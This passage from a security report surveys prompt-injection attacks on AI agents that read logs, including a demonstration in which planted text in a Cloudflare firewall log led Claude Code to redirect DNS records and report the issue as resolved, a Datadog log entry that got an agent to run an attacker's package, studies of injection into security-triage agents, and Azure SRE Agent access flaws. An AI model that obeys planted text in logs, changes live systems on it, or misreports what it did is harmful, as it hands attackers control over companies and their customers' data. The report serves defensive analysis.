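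Tenet disguised its text as output from a security scanner, with a "finding" about the company's DNS settings. Browsers and mail servers use DNS, the domain name system, to look up which machine to contact for a given name. A scanner's finding looks normal in a security log. When an analyst asked the agent to review the blocked requests, the agent started fixing the supposed problem.

In the demonstration, the agent, Cursor, changed an A record, which gives the numerical address for a name, and added a CNAME record, which makes one name an alias for another. The changes allowed web and email traffic to go to the attacker's domain. The agent then reported the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek, so the analyst had no obvious reason to look further.

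If this happened to the lamp shop, customers who typed the correct address could land on the attacker's copy of the site and enter their card numbers there. The attacker could probably get a valid security certificate for the copy, because certificate issuers often check only that the applicant controls the domain. The attacker could also receive password-reset emails for the shop's other accounts. These are likely consequences of losing a domain, but the published reports of Tenet's demonstration describe no effects beyond the changed records.

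The attacker starts with a request that the firewall blocks and ends up controlling settings that only authorised staff should be able to change. This is lateral movement in the strict sense, although the attacker never logs in or runs a program.

### Two connectors in one agent

The agent used two MCP servers. One, a log connector, let it read Cloudflare's records through GraphQL, a query language. The other, a settings connector, let it make changes through Cloudflare's API, the interface that programs use to manage a customer's account. The agent read the planted text through the log connector and made the harmful change through the settings connector.

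A security reviewer could reasonably approve either connector on its own. The log connector can't change anything, and the settings connector doesn't need to show the agent any text from visitors. Text in the log can affect the DNS records only when the same agent has both. At the lamp shop, an engineer might connect the logs in March to investigate a wave of bots, and a colleague might connect the DNS settings in June to move the website. Text from bots could then influence where the website's traffic goes, without anyone having decided to allow it.

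Jeff Brown, a security practitioner quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), says that once an agent can both read a security log and change live systems, "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line".

Tenet says the same pattern occurs when companies combine other products, such as Splunk, a log search product, with a build system, or Datadog with Kubernetes, but it reports no tests of these examples. Each added connector can create several new combinations to review. An agent with five connectors that return outside text and four that can make changes has 20 pairs, and a fifth connector that can make changes would add five more.

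Blocking outbound network access by default, as Tenet recommends, wouldn't stop the Cloudflare attack, because the attack involves no download or data leak. The harmful change goes to Cloudflare's API, which the company has to allow for the agent to use the settings connector.

IANS recommends keeping agents that read logs away from DNS, identity systems and deployment pipelines, and requiring a person to approve any DNS change. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, so the records don't attribute the agent's changes to an engineer.

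Cloudflare uses a similar separation in its own security service, where a team of agents analyses security alerts and gives recommendations to human analysts (Cloudflare, 2026). Conventional software collects the evidence, and the models interpret it. An analyst could still act on a bad recommendation, but could first compare it with the evidence. Passing the recommendation to a second agent with write access would offer much less protection, as Tenet showed when a coding agent accepted Seer's advice.

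### Nine times out of ten

Tenet reports a 90% success rate for the Cloudflare attack against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. In SecurityWeek, Tenet gives the rate as "9 times out of 10", but none of the articles reporting it gives the number of trials. If nine of ten trials succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to nearly 100%. With 90 successes in 100 trials, the range would be about 82% to 95%. Even a 56% success rate would be serious for a company whose agent had both connectors.

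The result looks very different from Shah's LogJack trials, in which Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command word for word. Scoring may explain part of the gap, since Tenet would presumably count a changed DNS record as a success whatever command the agent used. Claude Code's instructions and tools also differ from those in Shah's test.

A more worrying explanation is that Tenet could adapt its text to the model, whereas Shah used the same texts for every model. Tenet says it used one AI agent to write an attack on another. Each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept, and the attacking agent tried again until the target complied. The two agents ran in separate sessions with memory switched off, so neither had information about the other.

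An attacker could rehearse in the same way on a private copy of Claude Code, and the intended victim would see only the finished text. SecurityWeek doesn't specify whether Tenet prepared the Cloudflare text like this. If Tenet did, the 90% is the success rate of the finished attack, excluding failed drafts. That rate would still matter to a company facing a patient attacker, but it would be a poor guide to how the model responds to a first attempt.

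The rate also applies only if the agent reads the planted record, which is less certain on a busy website that blocks thousands of requests a day. An attacker could make that more likely by sending the same text many times.

PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported attacks as controlled laboratory tests. Nothing in the coverage suggests that Tenet redirected a real customer's domain.

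### How many companies are exposed

Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup that it considered potentially susceptible, including six confirmed members of the Fortune 500. *The Architecture of Failure* (Hayes, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of more than 15,000 organisations, but the two figures count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
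| At least 48 organisations, six in the Fortune 500 | Potentially susceptible Cloudflare setups that Tenet found | SC Media |
| More than 15,000 organisations; 27% of the Fortune 1000 | Estimated exposure through Cloudflare | Hayes |
| 42% of the Fortune 500 | Companies that use Cloudflare | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 48% of the Fortune 500 | Companies that use Datadog | Infosecurity Magazine |
| More than 2,700 client tokens | Public Datadog keys that Tenet found | SC Media |

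None of these reports explains how Tenet identified the 48. Sentry's keys are easy to count because they appear in websites' code, but a company's website doesn't normally show which connectors its agents use. Tenet may have found configuration files that developers had published with their code. If so, the count would leave out companies that keep these files private, and could include some whose agents don't have permission to change DNS records.

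Infosecurity Magazine reports that the organisations with the setup include a trillion-dollar technology company, a global payments provider and a leading AI research lab. Its article opens by stating that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but its only figures close to half are the shares that use Cloudflare or Datadog. A company can use either product without connecting an agent to it.

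The 27% would mean about 270 companies, far more than Tenet's confirmed cases. *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (Callahan, 2026) repeats the percentage but adds little support, because both articles come from Forkast and neither explains the estimate. Forkast credits its reporting to "minds" and may generate it with AI. The figure of 48 is better evidence, even without a published method, because Tenet presents it as the number of organisations it found.

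### Datadog: a package on the engineer's machine

Datadog's client token is a public ingest key, like Sentry's. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these tokens in web page source code and in two headers that websites send with their pages. Those headers can specify where a browser should report problems, such as a page trying to load something the site's security rules forbid.

Datadog intends these tokens for website code that runs in visitors' browsers, although SC Media calls them "leaked". If the lamp shop replaced its token, the new one would be public as soon as the shop updated its website. Outsiders could therefore use each of the 2,700 tokens to write log entries. The count doesn't measure how many owners had an agent reading the logs, and one company may have several tokens.

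With a token, the attacker can send Datadog a log entry that is presented as an urgent diagnostic alert and contains a false error and a fix. When an engineer asks the agent to check for errors, the agent reads the entry and runs the recommended command, which downloads and runs the attacker's package. Tenet demonstrated this on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and the package sent out secrets from the machine's environment variables along with cloud credentials. The published reports give no success rate for Datadog.

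As in the June attack on Sentry, the damage comes from commands the agent runs in its own shell, so a company could lose its cloud credentials even if the agent can only read from Datadog.

The Cloudflare attack lets an intruder make one chosen change to a live system without a stolen password. The Datadog attack lets the intruder run a program on the engineer's machine and take any keys it finds there. Those keys may open many more systems, but the company may be able to cancel them before the intruder uses them.

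Infosecurity Magazine reports that attackers can also leave backdoors in an agent's configuration, memory or tools. A company that corrected its DNS records or replaced its stolen keys would therefore need to check the agent too, because the planted instructions could still be there when an engineer next used it.

### Product flaws and combined permissions

Tenet reported its findings to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June. It later told SC Media that everything had been, "where fixable, fixed before this talk", but the article doesn't list any fixes at Cloudflare or Datadog. Tenet also says the platforms acknowledge that they can't fix the underlying problem on their end. Sentry's reply supports this claim about Sentry, but the coverage includes no statement from Cloudflare or Datadog.

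Tenet found a separate, fixable flaw in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app. The app's sandbox restricted which outside addresses the agent could contact, and a gateway enforced the restriction by checking a digital pass. Tenet took a more permissive pass from its own environment and hid it in a document. When Claude analysed the document, the gateway accepted the pass and let data out. A gateway should not accept a pass issued for somebody else's environment, whatever the customer has connected. Anthropic fixed the flaw before the talk.

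A comparable error is harder to identify in the Cloudflare attack. The firewall correctly blocked the request, and analysts need the log to show what the request contained. The attack became possible when the customer gave one agent both the log connector and permission to change DNS records.

Cloudflare could still make that combination safer if its log connector marked the fields that visitors write and its settings connector required a person to confirm DNS changes. Confirmation would be the stronger defence because it wouldn't depend on the model.

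Tenet stresses that the attack works on Cloudflare's recommended configuration. According to SecurityWeek, the recommendation is for the managed firewall rule that blocks and logs the request. Cloudflare would be more responsible if it had also advised customers to give the same agent write access to DNS, but the coverage doesn't show that it did.

Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, compares the situation to the early days of cloud computing, when providers and customers took years to agree on who was responsible for what. He told TechSpective that Anthropic doesn't know enough about a customer's business to secure every conversation, and that Sentry can't see what an agent does with its data. Cloudflare also can't see what happens to its logs once they reach another company's agent. The customer is in the best position to see that a single agent has both connectors.

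Sternberg advises companies to map where their agents operate, what data they access and how much of it comes from outside, starting with the tools that read public data. Brown's suggested places to look include fraud alerts, support tickets, vendor bulletins and the mailboxes where staff forward suspected phishing emails.

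## Security analysis agents that read the attacker's own text

Tenet planted its Cloudflare attack in a security log. Analysts in a company's security operations centre (SOC) read such logs to watch for intrusions. They search records from across the company in a security information and event management system (SIEM), which also raises alerts. Agents now help analysts write incident summaries and triage alerts, which means deciding which to close and which to escalate. Some agents can also act against a suspected intruder.

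AIOpsShield replaces visitors' text with labels, which suits security analysis agents badly because that text is often the evidence. For example, an attacker might type a database command into the lamp shop's search box, hoping the database will run it. The web server logs the search, and the agent has to read it to recognise the attack. But the attacker can add a sentence to the same search claiming that the shop's security team sent it as a test. Replacing the search with a label would hide both the false claim and the attack.

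In *StateFence*, Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) measured how much evidence is lost when a filter removes text resembling instructions. They gave four models security records containing planted text and asked for indicators of compromise, the web addresses and other traces that help defenders recognise the same intruder elsewhere. Without the filter, three models found at least 97% of the indicators. With it, none found more than 75%.

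### Forty-eight combinations on a small model

*Poisoning the Watchtower*, which Pandey and Bhujang published in May 2026, tests four styles of planted text on three security tasks under four defences, 48 combinations in all. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, and gave it no tools, so planted text could affect only its judgement.

Each combination used 200 invented log entries. In the 120 that recorded attacks, Pandey and Bhujang added text to a field that outsiders can write, such as a web address or an attempted user name. The four styles were:

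- direct overrides, which tell the model to ignore its instructions
- persona hijacks, which claim to come from someone in authority, such as a security administrator
- context manipulation, which imitates the end of the log and adds an official-looking verdict
- obfuscated payloads, which dress an instruction up as encoded data

The model had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry benign, omitted or downplayed the attack in its summary, or recommended doing nothing.

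Direct overrides always failed at classification and succeeded at most 15% of the time on the other tasks. Obfuscated payloads never worked. With no defence in place, false claims of authority got 68% of malicious entries labelled benign, and context manipulation corrupted 96% of summaries.

The average success rate of attacks across all styles and tasks fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with the strongest. That average overstates how well the defences work, because it includes two styles that rarely or never worked and that a sensible attacker wouldn't use. The table gives the rate for whichever style worked best in each case.

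| Defence | Classification | Summaries | Recommended responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Fields tagged as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags and a keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Tags and a fixed choice of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

A fixed choice of answers had the lowest average, but it did no better than the keyword filter against the best style and was worse at classification than tags alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has few answers to choose from, deferring to a false authority more easily tips its verdict towards benign. Their margin of error is about 7 to 9 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

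Summarisation was the most vulnerable task under every defence. A summary can mislead without stating anything false, by leaving out the attack. According to the paper's tables, none of the summaries spoiled by context manipulation explicitly called the entry benign, so a monitor checking for that verdict would have missed them. This result may be unreliable, because the paper's example of a successful attack is a summary that does call the entry benign.

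Pandey and Bhujang don't report a run without planted text, so we can't directly tell how often the model overlooks attacks on its own. The runs with obfuscated payloads are a rough substitute. None of their summaries left out an attack, so the model probably wasn't omitting attacks on its own.

These rates are a poor guide to current models. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier research, and it predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time at classification when no defense was in place, but none succeeded against GPT-4o mini. Their own figures could become outdated just as quickly, and planted text might be less likely to survive intact in real logs, which software often shortens or reformats, than in their invented ones.

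### Newer models and a different weak point

Dai and Guerra-Manzanares tested newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-32B). The models had more trouble with triage, which meant assigning each alert a severity.

The reported "attack success" for triage runs from 27% to 56%, but it counts every wrong answer on a poisoned case, including those the model would have got wrong anyway. A fairer measure counts only the cases that a model got right with clean evidence and wrong with poisoned evidence, which made up 19% to 25%. For three of the models, that was still well above the 8% to 11% of poisoned summaries that failed for any reason. For Claude, the two figures were almost the same.

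Scoring may explain some of the difference from Pandey and Bhujang's results. A severity label had to match exactly, while a summary passed if it covered half of the important facts, even if it left out a crucial one.

Removing suspicious text made triage worse for all four models, raising the fairer measure to between 28% and 34%. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares think the filter destroyed useful context without protecting the severity decision. Their defence adds fixed rules that can overrule the model, for example by marking any alert as critical if it shows signs of a misused administrator account. This defence cut the rate to between 2% and 6%. They wrote the rules by hand for known kinds of attack, so an unfamiliar attack might not trigger them.

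Other attacks have succeeded far more often. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 83.4% across three production models. Filtering, stricter instructions and output checks together reduced the rate to 8.4%. Splitting the planted text across several log entries, so that a filter examining one entry at a time would never check the whole message, worked 76.4% of the time.

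Triage agents also make many mistakes without an attacker's help. In a benchmark that replays company telemetry, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found that every approach missed at least 40.4% of attack-related alerts. A company that discovers a wrongly closed alert may therefore struggle to tell whether planted text was responsible. The agent's explanation may not help. Wilson's *The Weight of Evidence* altered one piece of evidence per trial and found that changing a single field could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning stayed coherent.

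### Four outcomes in a company's own pipeline

Most of these tests start with the planted text already in the model's input. *Poisoning the SOC*, a study that Seymour of Salesforce presented as a poster at DEF CON in August 2026, also examined the earlier steps.

Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that a production SIEM preserves, then tested whether text in each field reached the agents and influenced them. A SIEM may truncate or drop a long browser identifier, in which case an attack that works in a prompt would fail in practice. The public abstract lists four outcomes but gives no success rates, number of trials or model names, so it is better evidence of which harms are possible than of how likely they are.

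The failure that Pandey and Bhujang measured is suppressed detection. In a decoy investigation, analysts spend their time on an uninvolved machine or account. If analysis is blocked, the agent can't reach any conclusion. With attacker-directed tool calls, the attacker uses the agent's own access against the company.

A defence can also block analysis. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening program placed in front of a security agent. The program raised the share of hostile inputs caught from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log lines. But like PromptGuard, it withholds whatever it flags. Unless the company sent every blocked record to a person, an attacker could hide evidence from the agent by deliberately including an obvious injection.

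### From a Windows machine to a Linux server

In the Black Hat Asia talk *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima (2026) demonstrated tool calls that moved an attacker to another machine. The talk concerns agents for digital forensics, the examination of computers after a suspected break-in. Nakajima connected an agent through an MCP server to Velociraptor, a forensics tool that collects evidence from many machines and can run commands on them.

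The attacker in this test already controlled a Windows machine and hid text in the settings of a scheduled task, where an investigator would look for signs of an intruder. The text imitated the end of the tool's reply so that the agent would treat what followed as an instruction. The agent then listed the other machines connected to Velociraptor, found one running Linux, and ran a program there that gave the attacker remote control.

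This is lateral movement in the strict sense, and a clear case of a confused deputy. The intruder had no login for the Linux machine, but the forensics tool used to investigate the break-in could run commands on both machines, which gave the intruder a way to spread the attack.

Nakajima gives no success rate for this attack. The 800 measured trials tested only whether planted text could hide the threat, and the results depended heavily on how the analyst worded the request. After a casual request, the planted text hid the threat in 98% of trials with Qwen3-235B, 88% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 74% with gpt-oss-120B and none with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the analyst asked for a fixed data format, it hid the threat in 12% of trials with gpt-oss-120B and none with the others.

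Nakajima attributes the improvement to the fixed format, but the formal request, unlike the casual one, also told the agent what to look for, including odd file paths and unusually high privileges. The planted text also demanded a particular sentence as the answer, which suited a casual reply better than a form. An attacker who expected a form could plant text written for one. Pandey and Bhujang found that a fixed choice of answers still let through a third of false authority claims, which is a reason not to rely on format alone.

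### Separating the provider's fields from the client's

A company whose security agent has to read hostile text can at least keep track of which text is hostile. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) proposes this for an agent that investigates intruders on AWS. The decoy is a storage folder that contains files with tempting names but that no employee has a reason to open. When someone accesses it, the agent reconstructs what happened and writes a report.

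Each audit record contains two groups of fields. AWS generates the time, source address, account and access key identifiers, folder name, action type and any error code. The client supplies the file name and browser identifier, and AWS records both as received. The client's fields are especially risky in a decoy folder, because an intruder who can write to it may create a file whose name is a message to the investigating agent.

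The prototype uses the division only to group events into sessions. A conventional program puts events in the same session if they share an address, key, account and folder, with no gap longer than 15 minutes. An intruder can't change the grouping with a cleverly worded file name, but can by waiting more than 15 minutes between actions. In one of the ten test scenarios, a 20-minute pause led the agent to treat one intrusion as two incidents.

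Manivannan and Alharthi specify four further changes that they haven't built:

- shorten the client's text and neutralise special characters
- let the grouping program compare only scrambled versions of it
- mark it as data in the model's prompt
- neutralise it again in the final report, so it can't alter the layout

The text would still appear in the report, because in their view "suppressing evidence is its own failure". This keeps the evidence that labels would remove, but the model still reads the attacker's words. Pandey and Bhujang's tagged fields worked similarly, and context manipulation still spoiled 75% of summaries.

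A model may also mistake one field for another. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) put imitation field boundaries inside untrusted text to make part of it look like trusted data. On records in JSON, a common data format, this fooled six models in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts. Neutralising the punctuation didn't reliably help, since a model may treat a neutralised quotation mark as a real one. A browser identifier could therefore appear to contain a second, harmless source address. A conventional program wouldn't make that mistake, so the separation of trusted and untrusted data is most dependable when such a program makes the decision.

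The provider's fields can mislead too. AWS may correctly record an employee's account when an intruder is using the employee's stolen key. Some identifiers for temporary AWS sessions also include a short name that the caller chooses, so the provider's fields can contain text written by outsiders.

None of the ten scenarios included planted instructions. Manivannan and Alharthi acknowledge this gap and say it must be closed before the system is used in production.

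### Which errors can reach another system

What planted text can do depends on what the agent can do after reading it.

| The agent can | Planted text could cause | Movement between systems |
|---|---|---|
| Close alerts and write summaries | A missed intrusion or a search of the wrong machine | None, though an intruder already inside gets more time |
| Query other tools | Private records copied into the agent's answer | Only if the attacker obtains something useful, such as a password, and uses it |
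| Block addresses, isolate machines or disable accounts | An outage, or staff locked out | The attacker affects another system but can't yet enter it |
| Run commands on other machines | The attacker's program running there | Yes, as Nakajima demonstrated |

Disabling an account might still help an intruder move laterally. If planted text led an agent to conclude that the lamp shop's only night-shift analyst was the intruder, the agent could lock that analyst out while the real intruder carried on. Koutidis and colleagues warn that a wrong response could cause an outage or help an attacker move laterally.

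The agent can choose only from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and other software writes the actual command. In a test with 54 alerts, it proposed 41 actions, all of which required approval, and the system carried out none. The list prevents planted text from adding a new command, but the text may still influence which address or user the agent targets. The software checks that an address has a valid format, so the address of the shop's payment provider would pass. *PocketAgents* (2026) accepts a similar limit for its defence agents, since a crafted log line could change their conclusion but not add to their permitted actions.

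Microsoft says its Security Copilot agents may take limited actions with approval from a user or administrator. According to Microsoft's security blog, its Defender product can automatically isolate machines, disable accounts and block addresses. These are different features, so the descriptions don't show that text in a log could trigger Defender's automatic response. A company would create that risk if it connected an agent's verdict to controls like these.

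Approval offers little protection against a wrongly closed alert, because the agent may not ask anyone before closing it. Restricting the agent's tools doesn't help either, since Nakajima found that a more limited Velociraptor role blocked the commands but not the hidden evidence or false leads. Wilson recommends monitoring these silent closures before noisy escalations. Analysts could do this by rechecking a random sample of closed alerts from the original records, without first reading the agent's explanation.

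## Azure SRE Agent: flaws in the agent service itself

In 2026 Microsoft fixed two flaws in the service that runs its Azure SRE Agent. One let outsiders watch what the agent was doing for another company, and the other let someone with limited access gain more. An attacker could exploit either flaw without planting text for the agent to read, which the attacks by Tenable, Tenet and the other researchers all required.

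### What the agent can do

Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in systems on Azure and became generally available on 10 March 2026. It can restart services, add capacity and roll back releases, according to PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure’s SRE Agent (CVE-2026-32173)*. Microsoft also lets customers connect it to AWS and Google Cloud.

Azure SRE Agent normally uses a managed identity, an account that Azure creates for the agent, whereas Google's Cloud Assist uses the engineer's permissions in chat. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the customer chooses a permission level and the resource groups (sets of related cloud resources) that the identity can use. The agent can also use an administrator's permissions for a single operation.

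| Source of authority | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|
| Its own identity, Reader level | Read resources, logs and metrics in the chosen groups; close alerts and change monitoring settings across the subscription |
| Its own identity, Privileged level | All of the above, and change resources in the chosen groups |
| An administrator's permissions | One operation that its own identity can't perform, if the administrator authorises it |

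The Reader level is not quite read-only. Because a subscription can contain many resource groups, the agent can close alerts about systems outside the groups the customer chose.

An employee's role limits what they can do with the agent. Microsoft's *User roles* describes one role for auditors, who can view the agent's conversations, and one for engineers, who can also chat and request actions. Only administrators can approve those actions. The agent waits for approval in Review mode but not in Autonomous mode. Microsoft says its servers always enforce the roles, even if a web page shows a button that the user has no permission to use. Both 2026 flaws were failures of access checks on Microsoft's side.

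### A valid token from the wrong company

The service streams the agent's activity live while the agent works. Yanir Tsarimi, a researcher at the security company Enclave AI, found that an outsider could receive another company's stream. Microsoft disclosed the flaw as CVE-2026-32173 on 2 April 2026 and rated its severity 8.6 out of 10. Enclave published its account on 20 April.

A caller needed a token to connect to the stream. A token is a signed digital pass, issued here by Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing accounts. Each organisation has its own directory of accounts in Entra ID, called a tenant. Microsoft had set up the agent service to accept tokens from any tenant, and anyone can get an Entra ID account for free.

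Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026) reports, quoting Tsarimi, that the service checked that the token was valid and intended for the service, but never checked whether the caller belonged to the customer's tenant or had any role on the agent. It then sent every event to everyone who had connected.

If the lamp shop had used the agent, a stranger could have opened a free account, obtained a genuine token and connected to the shop's stream. The stranger would also have needed the agent's web address, but Enclave found these addresses predictable. The attack took about 15 lines of code.

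The service didn't compare the caller's tenant with the agent's owner, although it had the information it needed to do so and refuse the stranger. SecurityV0 (2026), a security vendor, points out that each token identifies the tenant that issued it, so the stranger's token would have identified the stranger's own directory. Accepting tokens from many tenants isn't a mistake in itself, since a service with many corporate customers may need to.

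Microsoft classified the flaw as improper authentication, which means failing to verify who a caller is. yack.one's *CVE-2026-32173*, a copy of the public record, also lists incorrect authorisation, which means failing to properly check what a caller is allowed to do. Incorrect authorisation fits Tsarimi's account better, because the token was genuine and correctly identified an outsider.

### Secrets in the activity stream

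The stream carried the engineer's requests, the agent's answers and internal reasoning, and the full text and output of every command the agent ran. Enclave's researchers listened to the stream from an agent in their own test environment and saw the agent return deployment credentials for live web applications during a routine task. The test shows what the stream could contain, but not what any customer lost.

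Command output can contain credentials because an agent may need to look up an application's settings to find out why it failed. Even if a company keeps its passwords in a well-protected store, a password is only as safe as the stream once the agent retrieves and displays it. SecurityV0 warns that companies' rules against data leaks often don't cover such streams because the messages are short-lived.

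Saved conversations could create a similar problem inside the company. Microsoft suggests giving the auditor's role to compliance teams and others who need to see what the agent does. If a conversation includes a command's output, an auditor might find a password there that they don't have permission to look up.

The stream would have been useful to an intruder even if it contained no passwords. Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher at the financial infrastructure company SIX Group, told Network World that reading it could be like watching "a privileged operator think out loud". Intruders normally have to work hard to learn how a company's systems fit together, but the agent may already have collected that information to diagnose a fault.

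### Why victims had no record

Tsarimi wrote that an eavesdropper left no trace on the victim's side. A company couldn't detect the connection at the time, investigate it later, or work out what the eavesdropper had seen.

Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw, and STAR Labs' *Azure SRE Agent* (2026) lists it as not exploited. MITRE's catalogue record, *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that also lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment on 3 April, more than two weeks before Enclave described the method.

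Victims had no way to notice an attack, so the lack of reported attacks means little unless Microsoft's servers logged the tenant of every caller. With those logs, Microsoft could have searched for outsiders and found none.

A provider can sometimes give its customers details of a breach, as a later case shows. In November 2026, Microsoft warned organisations that attackers had exploited a flaw in Entra Connect Health, a service that monitors companies' login systems. The flaw had gone unnoticed for three and a half months, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (2026), but Microsoft could still tell affected organisations that someone had read their data, list the types of information involved, and give them a script to check the current values.

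The attackers got technical contacts' email addresses and some configuration details, but no passwords. The main worry was that they would use these details to make phishing emails convincing. Anyone who had listened to an SRE agent could have done the same with much more specific details, such as the fault an engineer was trying to fix at the time.

### From listening to moving

Judging from Enclave's test, reading the agent's stream could have led to lateral movement, although reading it isn't lateral movement in itself. Suppose the lamp shop's agent displays the deployment credentials for the shop's website while a stranger is listening. The stranger could use them to move from the stream into a separate system, the website, and publish an altered version that copies customers' card numbers.

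The intruder in this example uses the stolen credential directly, as in ordinary lateral movement. The agent does only what the shop's engineer asked, so it isn't a confused deputy, and a model that resisted every planted instruction would give no protection.

Several things could still stop the attack. The stranger has to be connected when the credential appears, although a program could listen for weeks. The credential must still work when the stranger tries it, and the website must accept it from an outside network. A read-only credential wouldn't let the stranger change the site. Hagenah cautioned that the exposure didn't automatically compromise a customer's infrastructure.

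Research on Entra Connect Health supports the idea that read access can turn into write access. In *Read-Only Is a Lie*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) started with a role meant only for viewing settings. With one request, they obtained a live secret that a company's software uses to log in to Microsoft's cloud. A minute later they had more keys, including one that allowed writing.

Attackers have also stolen keys through a flaw in another Azure service, API Management, which companies use to run the interfaces between their programs. Norwegian authorities linked the flaw to attacks on energy companies, the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported in *ثغرة «مايكروسوفت» تهدد شركات الطاقة*. Okaz doesn't say whether the attackers used the stolen keys to enter other systems.

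An attacker might also have planted text for the SRE agent to read while listening to its stream, though nobody has reported trying this. They wouldn't have needed an engineer to click a link, as Tenable's Gemini scenario required, because the stream would have given them the agent's output. They could also have seen why the agent rejected a false explanation and written a more convincing one.

### The August flaw

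On 6 August 2026, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2026-62830, which has a severity score of 9.9. Arghire's *Microsoft, Apple Release Fresh Security Updates* lists four flaws with that score in the day's batch, including this one, and three that scored 10.

In its one-sentence public description, Microsoft says that missing authorisation in Azure SRE Agent lets "an authorized attacker" gain more privileges over a network. This means an attacker who already has some legitimate access. According to the score sheet in Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), the attack is simple, needs only low privileges and requires no action by anyone else. The score sheet rates the possible effects as high for reading data, changing data and disrupting services.

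The sheet also gives the scope as "changed", which in CVSS, the standard scoring system, means that a flaw in one component can affect resources outside that component's security controls. For example, the scope would be changed if a flaw in the agent service let an intruder alter the lamp shop's database, which has its own access rules, but unchanged if the intruder could only alter settings within the agent service.

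A changed scope raises the score, partly because the formula multiplies the total by 1.08. STAR Labs' *Azure CycleCloud* (2026) lists a flaw in another Azure product that scores 8.8 and has the same ratings as the August flaw, except that its scope is unchanged.

Scorers can disagree about scope. Microsoft marked the April flaw's scope as changed, which gave a score of 8.6, while the US National Vulnerability Database marked it as unchanged and scored the flaw 7.5. The scope label also doesn't identify the resources at risk. For the August flaw, they might be the customer's own cloud systems, another customer's, or something inside Microsoft's service.

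Microsoft also hasn't said what access an attacker needed to start with. It rated the April flaw as needing no privileges, even though the attacker had to have a free account. If it applied the same standard in August, a free account alone wouldn't have been enough. An engineer who could request actions may also have been able to approve them, but other explanations fit the sentence equally well.

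*CVSS 9.9 Flaw in Azure SRE Agent Breaks OBO Flow* (Callahan, 2026) attributes the flaw to the process by which the agent borrows an administrator's permissions, and says an attacker could inherit all the permissions of the agent's identity. Microsoft's sentence doesn't mention that process. *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeats Microsoft's sentence without adding a cause. Callahan's explanation is possible but unsupported. If it is right, the damage would depend on which resource groups the customer had given the agent access to.

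Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for August 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft considers exploitation "less likely". This forecast is compatible with a score of 9.9 because the score measures how bad an attack could be and how easy it would be to carry out, not how likely anyone is to try.

More details may come out later. *Microsoft Researcher Reveals How Three Chained Azure Flaws Enabled Cross-Tenant Identity Takeover* (Witts, 2026) describes a flaw in Azure Automation, another service that runs tasks for customers. That flaw also scored 9.9 and could have let attackers steal other customers' managed identities. A Microsoft researcher revealed the full method about a year after reporting it.

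### Fixes and what customers should review

Microsoft fixed both flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. This may also explain why it published so little. BeyondMachines' *Microsoft patches critical flaws in core Cloud Services* quotes notices for earlier flaws of this kind, in which Microsoft says it has already dealt with the problem and is publishing only "to provide further transparency".

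The April fix stopped outsiders from connecting but did not protect any passwords they might already have seen. Enclave advised organisations that used the agent during its public preview to treat that period as potentially exposed, and to review any credentials, configuration data or other sensitive information that passed through the agent's conversations or command output. SecurityV0 extends the period to the date of the fix and suggests listing the agent's sessions, the systems each session touched, and the commands that returned sensitive information.

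Victims have no record of who listened, so a company can't limit this review to sessions it knows someone overheard. If the lamp shop's agent displayed a database password in February and the password still works, the safe choice is to replace it.

For the August flaw, Callahan advises customers to check which roles they have assigned to the agent's identity and to watch for unusual increases in privileges. This advice is sensible whatever the cause turns out to be, because an attacker who took control of the agent could do only what its permissions allowed.

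Customers can reduce the damage from a flaw like the one in April by giving the agent a narrow identity and keeping secrets out of its output, but only Microsoft can separate one customer's stream from another's. Hagenah says the service should check that a caller belongs to the right tenant, may use that agent, and may see that stream or conversation. The tenant check would have blocked the stranger Enclave described, and the other two would also stop an employee in the lamp shop's marketing team from watching the agent repair the payments system.

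SecurityV0 also recommends logging each caller's tenant, session and connection duration. If the log held only user names, an outsider could go unnoticed, because they would look like any other user with a valid login.

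## How the cases compare and how published threat models classify them

The table compares the seven cases and splits two of them. It separates the attacks on Cloudflare and Datadog because they reached different systems, and the tests on security agents because only one of them reached another system.

| Case | Who could write | What the agent read | Whose authority it used | Movement into a different system | Evidence |
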